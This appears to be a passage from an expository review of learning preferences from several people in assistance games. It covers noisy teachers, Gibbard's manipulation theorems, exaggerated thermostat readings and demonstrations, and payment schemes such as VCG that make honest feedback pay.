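The design of the test probably exaggerates both advantages. With β = 0.01, the second professor prefers a paper worth 8 to one worth 1 only 52% of the time. A randomly assigned teacher therefore had a two-in-three chance of being someone who chose almost at random. The fixed-schedule methods learned only from the second professor, so part of their disadvantage came from their teacher rather than their timing. The experiment still shows that a planner can use large differences in reliability when it knows about them.

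A second test applied the method to a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial. The arms were two vaccines and no vaccine, and the "teachers" were symptom surveys, antigen tests and PCR tests, with estimated costs of $1.20, $42 and $62. Picking arms at random without testing anyone earned slightly more reward than ATS but never identified the better vaccine. Only ATS both earned a high reward and identified the better vaccine. The non-strategic assumption is true of a PCR test, because its result cannot be exaggerated to influence the decision.

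Designers rarely know each teacher's β, but they can estimate it up to a common scale by having every teacher compare the same two items many times. If one teacher picks the better item 80% of the time and another picks it 95% of the time, their estimates are ln 4 = 1.39 and ln 19 = 2.94, so the second teacher's β is about twice the first's. In simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish a nearly random teacher from a fairly reliable one.

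If the β values are right, a learner can eventually find the true reward even when its teachers differ in quality. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) proved that the learner's belief converges to the true reward as the number of random questions grows, provided that every teacher is Boltzmann-rational with a positive, finite β. β must be finite because a perfect teacher's choices reveal only the order of the items, while a noisy teacher's choices also reveal something about the gaps between them.

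The main limitation here is that all the teachers share one utility function, so none of them has a reason to mislead the assistant. If Ana always prefers 20 °C to 24 °C and Ben always prefers the reverse, no single utility function can explain both, and the model has to treat at least one person's answers as mistakes. Freedman and colleagues leave disagreement about values to social choice theory. They also warn that estimates of β might correlate with education or cultural background, which could lead an assistant to consult some groups too rarely.

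The method is also still small in scale. It updates exact probabilities over a coarse grid of possible utilities, which would not work for a reward function stored in a large neural network. Freedman and colleagues suggest approximate inference for that case.

### When the model of a person is wrong

Some errors in a fixed model have a provable limit, as in Fern and colleagues' entropy bound for a person who accepts only help that suits her goal. The assistant offers the action that is acceptable for the most probable set of remaining goals. If she rejects it, the goals still possible have at most half the earlier probability. After n rejections they have at most 2^−n of the original probability, and her true goal is among them. If that goal started with a probability of 1/8, she can reject at most three offers.

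The assistant may be wrong about which goals are common. Fern and colleagues proved that its expected number of rejected offers is at most the entropy of the true goal distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed distributions, a measure of how much they differ. An assistant that treats 1,024 goals as equally likely will therefore make at most ten rejected offers per episode on average, whatever the true frequencies. However, the proof requires the assistant to know which actions a person would find acceptable for each goal. If the person takes an action that is unacceptable under the model, the assistant may rule out their true goal.

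A more serious error is to misjudge whether people are trying to teach the assistant. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* compares the two ways of getting this wrong. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a human with policy H and an assistant with policy R both receive. H₀ is the literal human, who ignores the assistant's learning, and R₀ is the assistant's best response to her. H₁ is the pedagogic human, who does at least as well as H₀ when paired with R₀, and R₁ is the assistant's best response to H₁. H₁ need not be a best response, so she can still be quite irrational. The theorem says that in any game with a common payoff,

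U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof has one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is a best response to H₁, so U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀).
2. H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with R₀, so U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).
3. R₀ is a best response to H₀, so U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

An assistant designed for literal people therefore does at least as well as planned if people are actually teaching it, whereas wrongly assuming that people are teaching can make an assistant do worse than planned.

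The paper gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk and tries to infer whether it may cross the grass. If crossing is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to make the point. If crossing is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose both possibilities are equally likely at first. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal assistant gives a probability of 1/3 that the grass is allowed, and the pedagogic assistant gives 0. If we score each assistant by the squared error of its probability, the average losses are:

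| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant expects a literal human | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| Assistant expects a pedagogic human | 0.250 | 0 |

The pedagogic assistant is perfect when its model of the person is right. But if the person is actually literal and happens to take the pavement beside grass she could have crossed, the assistant becomes certain of something false.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* also tests the two assistants on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or lost the person 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. All participants earned two cents per point. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would see their moves and use that information in a different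 grid, and that the learner's points would count towards their own bonus. The assistants then tried to identify the reward function from the recorded moves.

As the theorem predicts, the literal assistant did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pedagogic assistant did with people who were not. But even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic assistant did slightly worse than the literal one. This difference was not statistically significant, so it is safest to conclude that modelling the teaching brought no measurable benefit.

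One reason is that people differed. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the first group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. In simulations where 70% of the humans followed the pedagogic model and the rest were literal, the pedagogic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. Another simulation let each human mix the two styles from move to move. The pedagogic assistant was right 97% of the time when everyone had an even mix, but only 90% of the time when the mixes were fitted to each real person. An accuracy of 90% would still have beaten the literal assistant, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

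Giving the pedagogic assistant a mixed model that predicted people's moves much better did not help either. The paper explains that a model can predict behaviour better but be worse for inferring the preferences behind it. In its nine-observation example, one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does. Yet when Bayes' rule is used to infer preferences from that behaviour, the true preferences get a probability of 1/8 under the first model and 4/27 under the second. Choosing a human model by its predictions alone is therefore risky. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each of their eight models and tested it with the other seven.

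### Why the theorem needs a shared payoff

The second line of the proof assumes that when a person improves her response to the assistant, the payoff we use to judge the assistant also improves. This is true by definition with a common payoff, but when several principals disagree, Ana's improvement raises only her own reward and may lower social welfare.

In the office dial example, suppose the assistant averages the readings. Ana's and Ben's ideal temperatures are independent draws from a bell curve centred on 22 °C with a standard deviation of 2, and neither knows the other's. They set their dials without error, and the scale is long enough that its ends do not matter. If both set their dials to their ideal temperatures, the expected total loss is 4, or 2 each.

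Since Ana expects Ben's reading to be 22 on average, her best reading is 2t − 22, where t is her ideal. If her ideal is 20, she sets her dial to 18, so that the average with 22 is 20. If only Ana exaggerates, her expected loss falls from 2 to 1, while Ben's rises from 2 to 5. Ben has the same incentive, and his exaggerated readings still average 22, so Ana's best reading stays the same. When both exaggerate, each has an expected loss of 4, which doubles the total to 8. Neither can gain by being honest while the other exaggerates.

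An assistant that expected this exaggeration would halve each reading's distance from 22 before averaging. If people do exaggerate, this recovers their true ideals and the expected total loss returns to 4. If they are honest, the assistant moves the room too little and the loss is 5. In this office, wrongly treating strategic people as honest produces a larger loss than wrongly treating honest people as strategic, which reverses the theorem's ranking.

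The other two lines of the proof still hold when U is social welfare, because they depend only on the assistant choosing its best response. They guarantee that a correct model of the principals does at least as well as a wrong one, but they do not establish which wrong model is safer.

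## The case for modelling people as players with their own aims

Whether the office assistant should expect Ana and Ben to exaggerate depends on what they can gain from it. In two papers, from July and December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues argue that people who share an assistant can often gain from exaggerating. Most methods for learning from people assume that a demonstration represents what the demonstrator wants, but in the December paper Fickinger and colleagues warn that people whose rewards conflict have a "perverse incentive" to misrepresent their preferences.

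If people act on that incentive, their choice rules depend on the assistant's policy, so the POMDP no longer describes them. According to the July paper, "arguably the most promising approach" is to model the collaboration as a game in which human and robot are both aware of their influence on each other.

A designer might instead look for a policy under which honesty is always in everyone's interest, so that a fixed rule would describe even selfish people correctly. Two theorems by Allan Gibbard severely limit which policies have this property.

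### Gibbard's theorems

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, studied what he called game forms. A game form is any procedure that turns people's actions into an outcome. Formally, it is a function g(s_1, …, s_N) that assigns an outcome to every combination of actions. The definition doesn't include people's preferences or specify which action is honest.

An action is dominant for Ana if no other action would give her a better outcome, whatever the others do. A game form is straightforward if everybody has a dominant action, whatever their preferences are. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, a person who can bring about any of those outcomes on her own. Majority voting between two options is straightforward, because a voter never gains by voting for the option she likes less. With a third option, voting is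 no longer straightforward, because a voter whose favourite cannot win may do better by voting for her second choice.

Vlek (2009) sets out the proof step by step in *Allan Gibbard*. It begins with a straightforward game form in which everybody plays a dominant action. To compare outcomes x and y, Gibbard asks which would win if all the players moved those two to the top of their rankings without changing the order between them. The answers form a collective ranking of all the outcomes. This ranking meets every condition of the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem except the ban on dictators. Since Arrow had proved that no method of ranking three or more options can meet all the conditions, somebody must be a dictator for the ranking, and that person is also a dictator for the game form.

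Letting the procedure choose at random helps only to a limited extent. In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, Gibbard (1978) proved that a procedure that produces a lottery over outcomes can be straightforward only if it is a random mixture of game forms that are each unilateral, meaning only one person can influence the outcome, or duple, meaning only two fixed outcomes are possible. For example, the assistant could toss a coin to set the room to either Ana's ideal temperature or Ben's. Neither would have a reason to lie, but the room would end up at 20 or 24 °C. The total loss would be 16 in either case, twice the loss at 22 °C.

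### Demonstrations as votes

To apply these results, Fickinger and colleagues suppose that each person performs a task once while the assistant watches, and the assistant then performs it too. Each performance is a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. If the world has finitely many states and actions and the task has a fixed length, there are finitely many trajectories. The assistant's learning method takes N trajectories, one from each person, and returns a probability distribution over trajectories for the assistant, so it is a game form regardless of the statistics it uses internally.

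Gibbard's theorem therefore applies to the learning method. Unless the method is one of the trivial kinds, some people will have preferences for which the best demonstration depends on what the others demonstrate.

A demonstration has no obvious honest version, as a ballot does, so we can call it misleading only if we have a rule that links preferences to honest behaviour. The non-strategic model provides such a rule, under which honest behaviour is whatever the person would do if she gave no thought to the assistant's learning. A designer could predict a selfish person's demonstration from her preferences alone if the method is straightforward, but otherwise may also need to know what she expects everyone else to do.

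The argument has two main conditions, one of which is that people care little about the demonstration itself. The July paper defines a person's utility as α times the value of her own demonstrations plus (1 − α) times the value of what the assistant does later, and it applies the 1973 theorem only when α is small enough. Ben loses nothing by turning a dial, so his α is effectively zero. A cook who has to eat the dish she demonstrates has more to lose by pretending, and some proposed remedies rely on losses of this sort.

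The other condition of Gibbard's theorem is that people may have any preferences. The office does not meet it, because Ana always prefers a temperature closer to her ideal to one further away on the same side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) uses office temperature as an example, and credits Hervé Moulin with characterising the rules under which no one can gain by lying. The best known of these rules picks the median report. The theorem therefore does not show that every shared thermostat gives people a reason to lie. Averaging does give them one. As *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains, anyone who finds the average too high or too low can gain if a false report would move it towards their ideal.

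Rewards for real tasks can have several peaks. A walker might like the path along the river and the path over the hill but dislike every route between them. Fickinger and colleagues therefore do not rely on single-peaked preferences. They also leave out payments, which make honesty worthwhile in some auctions, because they consider no transfer of money between demonstrators and the assistant.

### Misleading a learner that matches averages

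Even if a method can be manipulated, people might find it too hard to work out how. Some research on voting treats this difficulty as a safeguard. Fickinger and colleagues tested whether it protects maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008).

The method describes each trajectory τ by a list of feature totals, φ(τ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The reward is a weighted sum of these totals, with unknown weights w. In a deterministic world, the method gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(w · φ(τ)). This is the Boltzmann rule with whole trajectories as the options and β absorbed into the weights, so the method is itself a noisy-chooser model.

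The learner chooses the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

E_w[φ(τ)] = (1/N) Σ_i φ(τ_i).

The model's expected features must equal the average features of the demonstrations. This guarantee is useful when there is one demonstrator, because a learner that matches her expected features earns the same expected reward as she does, even if it gets her weights wrong.

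Ziebart and colleagues used the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They pooled the trips to learn one utility function for all the drivers. On test trips, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a route based on expected travel time. These drivers had no obvious reason to take a worse road to influence the model.

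People who want different things from the learner can turn the matching condition to their advantage. Suppose person i's own optimal behaviour would have expected features F_i. She wants the average to equal F_i, so she should give a demonstration with

φ(τ_i) = N F_i − Σ_{j≠i} φ(τ_j).

She works out the total that would produce her favourite average and subtracts what the others contribute. If no trajectory has the resulting features, she picks one as close as possible.

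Fickinger and colleagues find it by solving for how often she should take each action in each state at each step. In a grid of 30 cells, with four possible moves at each of 40 steps, that means 30 × 4 × 40 = 4,800 unknown numbers, whereas there are more than 10^24 possible trajectories, too many for her to check. The features depend linearly on the 4,800 numbers, and so do the rules of movement, such as the rule that she can leave a cell only as often as she has arrived in it. Finding the closest match is therefore a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

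This is not quite a perfect manipulation. The July paper explains that optimising directly for the robot's eventual behaviour is hard, so the solver targets the right average features instead. The solver also needs the other people's demonstrations as input, and a real person might have to guess them.

The July test used a grid of five by six cells with three features and a horizon of 40 steps. Two simulated humans each gave the robot one trajectory. The second human's weights on the features were (0.9, 1, 0), and the solver balanced the reward from her own trajectory against her influence on the robot. She faced two different partners:

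- The partner with weights (1, 0, 0) cared only about a feature that the second human liked almost as much as her favourite. In this case, her best choice was the trajectory she would have taken anyway.
- The partner with weights (0, 0, 1) cared only about a feature that was worth nothing to the second human. Here, the solver found that she did better with a trajectory that exaggerated her preferences.

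A person whose tastes stay the same should therefore behave differently depending on who shares the robot with her, which a fixed choice rule cannot represent. In the December paper's grid test, the solver took very little time, and social welfare rose significantly once the strategic human cared enough about her own trajectory to be honest. Both tests were small, and in both the other human was always honest.

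This learner fits a single reward function to people who want different things. The POMDP for several principals instead keeps a separate belief about each person, but the office example shows that this does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. Pooling does create a weakness of its own, because somebody who supplies nine of the ten trajectories controls nine tenths of the average. According to the December paper, the sheer number of messages was one of the ways pranksters corrupted the chatbot Tay.

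### The same formula in the office

In the dial example with a flat prior, the assistant sets the room to the average of the two readings. With two people, a misleading demonstration is twice one's own ideal minus the other person's reading. If Ana honestly reports 20 and Ben's ideal is 24, Ben should report 2 × 24 − 20 = 28.

The assistant then believes that the ideals are 20 and 28, so it sets the room to 24 °C as an even compromise. The total loss doubles from 8 to 16, as it did when Ana exaggerated.

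More data would make the assistant more confident in its wrong estimate. At β = 0.5, each reading has a standard deviation of 1 °C, so after 100 readings from Ben that scatter around 28 °C, the assistant's estimate of his ideal has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1 °C. His true ideal, 24 °C, is 40 standard deviations away. Even with a sensible prior, such as a normal distribution centred on 22 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the estimate would be 27.99 °C. If Ben then gave one honest reading of 24 °C, the estimate would move by only about 0.04 °C.

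The general pattern is familiar in statistics. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that a Bayesian learner whose model excludes the truth can still become increasingly certain. Under their conditions, its belief concentrates on the possibilities in the model that are closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The learner's stated uncertainty may not reveal the problem. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that under a wrong model, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time may do so far less often.

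Ben's exaggeration is especially hard to detect because an honest person with an ideal of 28 would produce the same readings, so the assistant's model fits them perfectly. A designer who compared the model's predictions with Ben's behaviour would find nothing wrong, and would need other evidence, such as the temperature he chooses when he is alone in the room.

### When both exaggerate

Ana may exaggerate too, and as before the two end up at opposite ends of the scale. If the dials run from 16 to 28, Ana reports 16 and Ben reports 28. The room returns to 22 °C and the total loss to 8, the same as if both had been honest.

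Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, solved this game in general. If two people have equal weight and their ideals lie on either side of the dial's midpoint, then in the only equilibrium they set their dials to opposite ends and the room settles at the midpoint. If both ideals lie on the same side, the person whose ideal is nearer the midpoint gets it exactly. For example, the midpoint of a dial from 10 to 28 is 19. Ben reports 28, Ana reports 12, and the room settles at her ideal of 20.

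The two people can reach the equilibrium without knowing each other's true ideals. As Li and colleagues point out, they can take turns adjusting their dials in response to the current readings. Similarly, with more people whose ideals all differ, at most one person chooses a setting between the ends of the scale. If someone does, the average equals that person's ideal. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, had already shown that the equilibrium outcome of such a vote is unique. In their example, four people with equal weight have ideals of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two vote 0, two vote 1, and the outcome is 0.5.

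In the office with dials from 16 to 28, the two exaggerations cancel out, but the assistant now believes that Ana wants 16 °C and Ben wants 28 °C. If Ana comes in alone on Saturday and the assistant relies on this belief, it will set the room to 16 °C. Her loss will be 16, even though nobody else is there to disagree with her. If Ben comes in alone on Sunday, the room will be 4 °C too warm for him. Insincere ballots matter little in an ordinary vote if the result is good, but an assistant that learns preferences is supposed to use them again, so false beliefs can do harm long after the decision that gave people a reason to exaggerate.

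### How often lying pays, and what it costs

Gibbard's theorems don't show how common manipulation is. By the standard definition, which *A Quantitative Gibbard Satterthwaite Theorem without Neutrality* (2014) states for voting, a rule is manipulable if even one combination of preferences lets somebody gain by misreporting. Honesty might be best for nearly all other combinations. Vlek adds that people might not exploit such a case, because they don't know enough about the other votes, can't work out what to do or have too much integrity.

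The December paper allows a rough estimate of how often strategy matters in a simple vote. Three people choose among three options, the option with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. Each person's utilities for the options add up to 1. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a third of all possible preferences are manipulable, meaning that the person's best vote depends on how the others vote.

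When three people vote on three options whose values to each person sum to 1, a person can gain by lying only if their second choice is worth more than 1/3 to them. Suppose the options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to Ana, and the other two people vote for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4. She has no reason to lie under any other combination of votes. If the others vote at random, this combination comes up two times in nine, and if Ana can't tell when it will, she does best by voting honestly.

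Averaging offers no such protection. In the earlier example where neither Ana nor Ben knew the other's ideal, each gained by exaggerating unless their own ideal was exactly 22 °C. They only needed to know what the other person would report on average. The reply that opportunities to manipulate may be rare is therefore much weaker for an assistant that averages than for a simple vote.

The harm from strategic behaviour also varies widely. Mutual exaggeration doubled the expected total loss when Ana and Ben did not know each other's ideals, but it did no immediate harm when they knew them and the ideals lay on either side of the midpoint of a dial from 16 to 28 °C. For very large groups whose average ideal is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Renault and Trannoy (2011) calculated that strategic voting moves the outcome by at most about 0.2, which would be 2.4 °C on that dial. By contrast, *Strategyproof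 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst case one strategic labeler can make the policy from an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad.

Some designers average people's answers even though this invites exaggeration, because averaging has other advantages. Li and colleagues note that organisations still average the scores in paper reviews and student evaluations of teaching, and that people who choose the mean may value its accuracy, its simplicity or the influence it gives to outliers. Renault and Trannoy see a benefit for minorities even when everyone votes strategically. If 60% of voters want 0 and 40% want 1, majority rule gives 0, while average voting gives 0.4.

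These comparisons measure how good a rule's decision is. They do not include what happens on the Saturday when Ana is alone in the office and the assistant acts on a preference she never had.

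## The case for making honest behaviour pay

Ana exaggerates on her dial because doing so has no downside for her. If she first had to spend some time at the temperature she dialled, she would have a reason to dial the one she likes. In their December 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations in situations like this. They call an assistance game "collegial" if people get enough of their reward through their own actions. A designer who can arrange this does not need to model people as strategic, because honest behaviour is then also the selfish choice and a fixed rule describes it.

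Their example is again Tay, which learned from anonymous Twitter accounts. They argue that pranksters would not have corrupted it if it had learned from people's work accounts, where people face consequences for posting racist messages.

Economists have studied several deterrents to lying, including guilt and concern for others. In models of "partial verification", a system detects any lie far enough from the truth and imposes an infinite penalty on the liar. Fickinger and colleagues describe their model as a soft version of this. In their model, the penalty for a false demonstration is whatever the person loses by acting against her own tastes.

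### How large the direct consequences must be

Suppose person i gives demonstration τ_i, the others give τ_−i, and the assistant's learning method g turns these into its own behaviour. Person i then maximises

w R_i(τ_i) + E[R_i(g(τ_i, τ_−i))].

The weight w measures how much the direct consequences of her demonstration matter to her compared with what the assistant does later. The July paper's α is the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, with w = α/(1 − α).

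If all rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, Fickinger and colleagues state that every mechanism is straightforward when w > M. For a single choice, the proof takes three steps:

1. If Ana picks an option that is worse for her than her favourite, she loses at least 1 in direct reward, because rewards are whole numbers. With the weight, this costs her at least w.
2. The assistant's later action is worth between 0 and M to her, so her choice can improve it by at most M.
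3. If w > M, the loss is larger than any possible gain, whatever the others do and however the assistant learns.

If two options tie for best, Ana can still choose between them strategically without losing anything, so the proof requires her to have a single favourite. It also requires M to be at least as large as the total reward from everything the assistant does later, but the paper defines M as the largest reward for one step. If the assistant acts for 40 steps, as in the July paper's grid experiment, its behaviour could be worth up to 40M, and w would have to exceed that.

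For rewards that are not whole numbers, the bound becomes w > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between a person's best reward and any lower one. The proof is the same, except that the loss from a lie is now at least wγ.

In the office, suppose the dials run from 16 to 28 °C in whole degrees and everyone's ideal is one of the marks. Each person first spends w days alone at the temperature on their dial. The assistant then averages the readings and sets the room for one shared day. If Ben's dial is at 24 and Ana's ideal is 20, her total loss is:

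| Days alone | Ana dials 20 | Ana dials 19 | Ana dials 18 | Ana dials 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.25 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 9 | 32 |

With no days alone, she does best by dialling 16. After one day she still exaggerates by a degree, and after two she is honest. Someone whose ideal is 16 is already at the end of the dial and cannot exaggerate, so the hardest case is an ideal of 17 when the other dial is at 28. Honesty then requires w > 5.25, so six days are enough for everybody.

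The general bound is far higher. Squared losses in this office range from 0 to 144, so M is 144 and the bound requires 145 days alone before one shared day. It is this high because it covers every possible learning method, including an absurd one that sets the room to 28 when Ana dials 16 and to 16 when she dials 17. If the dial had marks every tenth of a degree, γ would fall to 0.01 and the bound would rise to 14,400 days, or about 39 years, while averaging would need only 60 days.

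On a dial without marks, γ is zero and no weight makes people completely honest. A tiny exaggeration barely hurts Ana, because her loss is nearly flat around her ideal, and it still moves the shared temperature in her favour. If both people respond to each other, each overshoots by 1/w degrees, so the exaggeration is small when w is large. With ten days alone, Ana dials 19.9 and Ben 24.1. An assistant that later relied on those readings when one of them was alone would be wrong by a tenth of a degree, whereas with no days alone it could be wrong by four degrees. The non-strategic model is therefore nearly correct with ten days alone, even though the theorem gives no guarantee here.

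Noise weakens the guarantee in a similar way, because the proof assumes that people always pick their best option. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes picks worse options, and how often she does so depends partly on what the assistant will do later. Her rule for choosing is therefore only approximately fixed, although the approximation improves as w grows.

### Voting by demonstrating

The July 2020 paper studies people who take turns controlling a shared system. On each turn, a person picks an option, which takes effect. The assistant sees the choice but not the reward. After everyone has had n turns, the assistant makes one choice.

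Call a turn truthful if the person picks a favourite option, and let q be some share of truthful turns, such as 90%. If R* is the value of her favourite and γ the gap to her next best option, Fickinger and colleagues show that any strategy with a truthful share below q is worse than a truthful one once

n > R* / ((1 − q)γ).

The reason again comes from comparing her losses with her possible gain. She wastes more than (1 − q)n turns and loses at least γ on each, while the assistant's single choice can give her at most R*. This assumes that the others don't change their own actions in response to hers.

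If Ana's options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, strategies that are truthful less than half the time are dominated after 10 turns, and those that are truthful less than 90% of the time are dominated after 50. Ruling out the first group is enough if the assistant counts each person's most frequent choice as her vote, because casting a false vote would mean giving up at least half her turns. If no option is worth more than C to anybody and everyone's favourite is worth over ε more than their next option, voting is therefore strategyproof when each person has n > 2C/ε turns. With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, each person needs more than 20 turns.

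Even one turn in which a person's vote also takes effect directly can make honest voting the better choice. In the earlier vote among three people and three options, a false vote could at best get Ana her second choice instead of a three-way tie, which was worth 1/3 to her. If her vote also takes effect directly, with weight w, she loses w times the difference in value between her first and second choices by voting falsely. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and w = 1, she would gain 0.07 and lose 0.10, so she votes honestly. With values of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07 and the same weight, she would gain 0.12 and lose only 0.03, so she votes falsely.

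The manipulable share of preferences, measured as the area where the gain exceeds the cost, is 1/(3(1 + 2w)) of the total. It falls from 1/3 at w = 0 to 1/9 at w = 1, as the December 2020 paper states, so demonstrating a vote instead of announcing it protects 2/9 of all preferences. At w = 10 the share is 1/63, and it never reaches zero. The July 2020 paper gives 1/9 as the share that people can manipulate by announcing a vote but not by demonstrating it, which would leave 2/9 still manipulable. Its theorem appears to give the remaining share in place of the difference.

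### Low stakes now, high stakes later

The weight w is a ratio, and a useful assistant tends to make it small. Fickinger and colleagues note that α falls as the robot acts more often. If Ana and Ben demonstrate for a week and the assistant then runs the office for ten years, w is about 0.002. A tenant who spends ten minutes answering a questionnaire for a heating system that will run for decades has even less to lose from a false answer. The guarantee doesn't cover her, or anyone else whose choices matter little now but greatly affect how the assistant behaves later.

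A designer can raise w by lengthening the demonstrations, but this delays the assistant's benefits. While people take turns controlling the system, it serves whoever is in control rather than the group. In the example with C = 1 and ε = 0.1, ten people would take more than 200 turns before the assistant made its first choice. In the December paper's grid world, the strategic person became honest only when the weight on her own trajectory exceeded 100. That number isn't directly comparable with the bounds, because the solver weighs her reward against a squared distance between feature totals, but it gives no reason to think ordinary stakes are enough.

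People who honestly demonstrate only their favourites may also leave out information the assistant needs. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ana and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither demonstrates it because it is neither's favourite. Fickinger and colleagues therefore add a rule that a person's choice takes effect only if she has not made it before. Impatient people then take their favourite first and their second choice next, which reveals their full ranking. An option earns one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and so on. Half the time the assistant picks among the options with equal chances, and half the time it picks with chances proportional to their points.

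With K options, the best possible welfare is at most on the order of √(K log K) times what this procedure achieves, even in the worst case. In the example, the assistant picks the middle option only 30% of the time. The incentive to behave honestly also depends on impatience, because a very patient person loses almost nothing by taking her options in a false order.

### Charging people for their influence

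Where demonstrations have no natural cost, a designer can add one by charging money. The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the loss her participation causes the others.

Suppose one unit of loss in the office is worth $1 to both people. Without Ana, the room would be at Ben's 24 °C. With honest readings it is at 22, which gives Ben a loss of 4, so Ana pays $4. Her total loss, including her own discomfort, is 8. If she dials 16 instead, the room goes to 20 and she is comfortable, but she pays $16. In general, her discomfort plus her payment equals the total loss that the assistant tries to minimise, so she wants the assistant to have her true ideal.

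*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to groups that share one language model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, a function that scores possible answers. The provider trains the model to maximise the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. Without charges, a group that gives at least some value to every answer, and more to some than to others, can always gain by lying, for example by understating the value of the answer it likes least. With VCG-type charges, honesty is a dominant strategy. If errors in measuring the rewards are at most ε, lying gains a group at most 2ε per member.

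The guarantee requires one extra training run per group, to find out what the other groups would have received without that group. If the provider stops those runs early, honesty is still a dominant strategy, but the provider may have to pay groups instead of charging them. The method also requires the objective to be a sum, so it does not cover an assistant that maximises the smallest reward, which is one of the choices of W in the multi-principal game.

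VCG also assumes an exact optimum, which is a more serious difficulty for an assistant that plans with a POMDP. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) rejects VCG because finding the best language model exactly is intractable, and honesty may no longer be the best strategy when the choice is suboptimal. Planners for large POMDPs are also approximate, so charges based on their plans carry the same risk.

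*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the non-strategic model. In its method, each person compares pairs of outcomes, and an honest person answers by the Boltzmann rule. The planner estimates everyone's costs from the answers and then applies VCG. Because these estimates contain errors, a person can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions roughly halve it. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this kind of guarantee ε-strategyproofness, meaning that nobody can gain more than ε by misreporting.

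In a simulated electricity market, households told a grid operator how much they minded changes to their heating and cooling. After 1,000 questions, a household that overstated its cost parameters by 0.2 gained up to 0.22 in utility when the operator paid the stated costs, but only 0.01 under VCG. Few real households would answer 1,000 questions. The proof also assumes that costs are a linear function of known features and never change.

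If β is unknown, the planner can estimate it by offering a person two identical outcomes with different payments and observing how often she takes the larger payment. Since the outcomes are the same, her choices depend only on the money and on β.

All these methods assume that people value money in the same way. Fickinger and colleagues point out that, in voting systems where people pay to express stronger preferences, willingness to pay is a poor measure of utility when some voters are much richer than others. If $4 means little to Ana and a lot to Ben, the room will end up closer to her ideal. VCG payments also do not generally sum to zero. In the office, the assistant collects $8, and refunding Ana's own charge would restore her reason to exaggerate.

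### Paying for agreement or accuracy

Other payment schemes reward answers that fit with other people's. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents one for pairwise comparisons. Suppose a woman says she prefers tuna sushi to egg. The scheme uses the answers of two other people, one who compared salmon with egg and one who compared salmon with tuna. She gains if salmon beat egg but lost to tuna, and she pays a penalty if it beat tuna but lost to egg. If people have similar tastes and she does prefer tuna, the first result is more likely than the second.

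Honesty is an equilibrium here rather than a dominant strategy, so being honest is each person's best choice if the others are honest too. In data from 249 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi, more than 75% would have earned a positive amount with their real answers, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to rankings. Each person's pay depends on how many pairs she puts in the same order as a peer. If the peer is honest, an honest ranking gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of pay as a false one, so the result also holds for people who dislike risk. The model allows people to differ in how noisy they are, but assumes a single underlying order that everybody perceives imperfectly.

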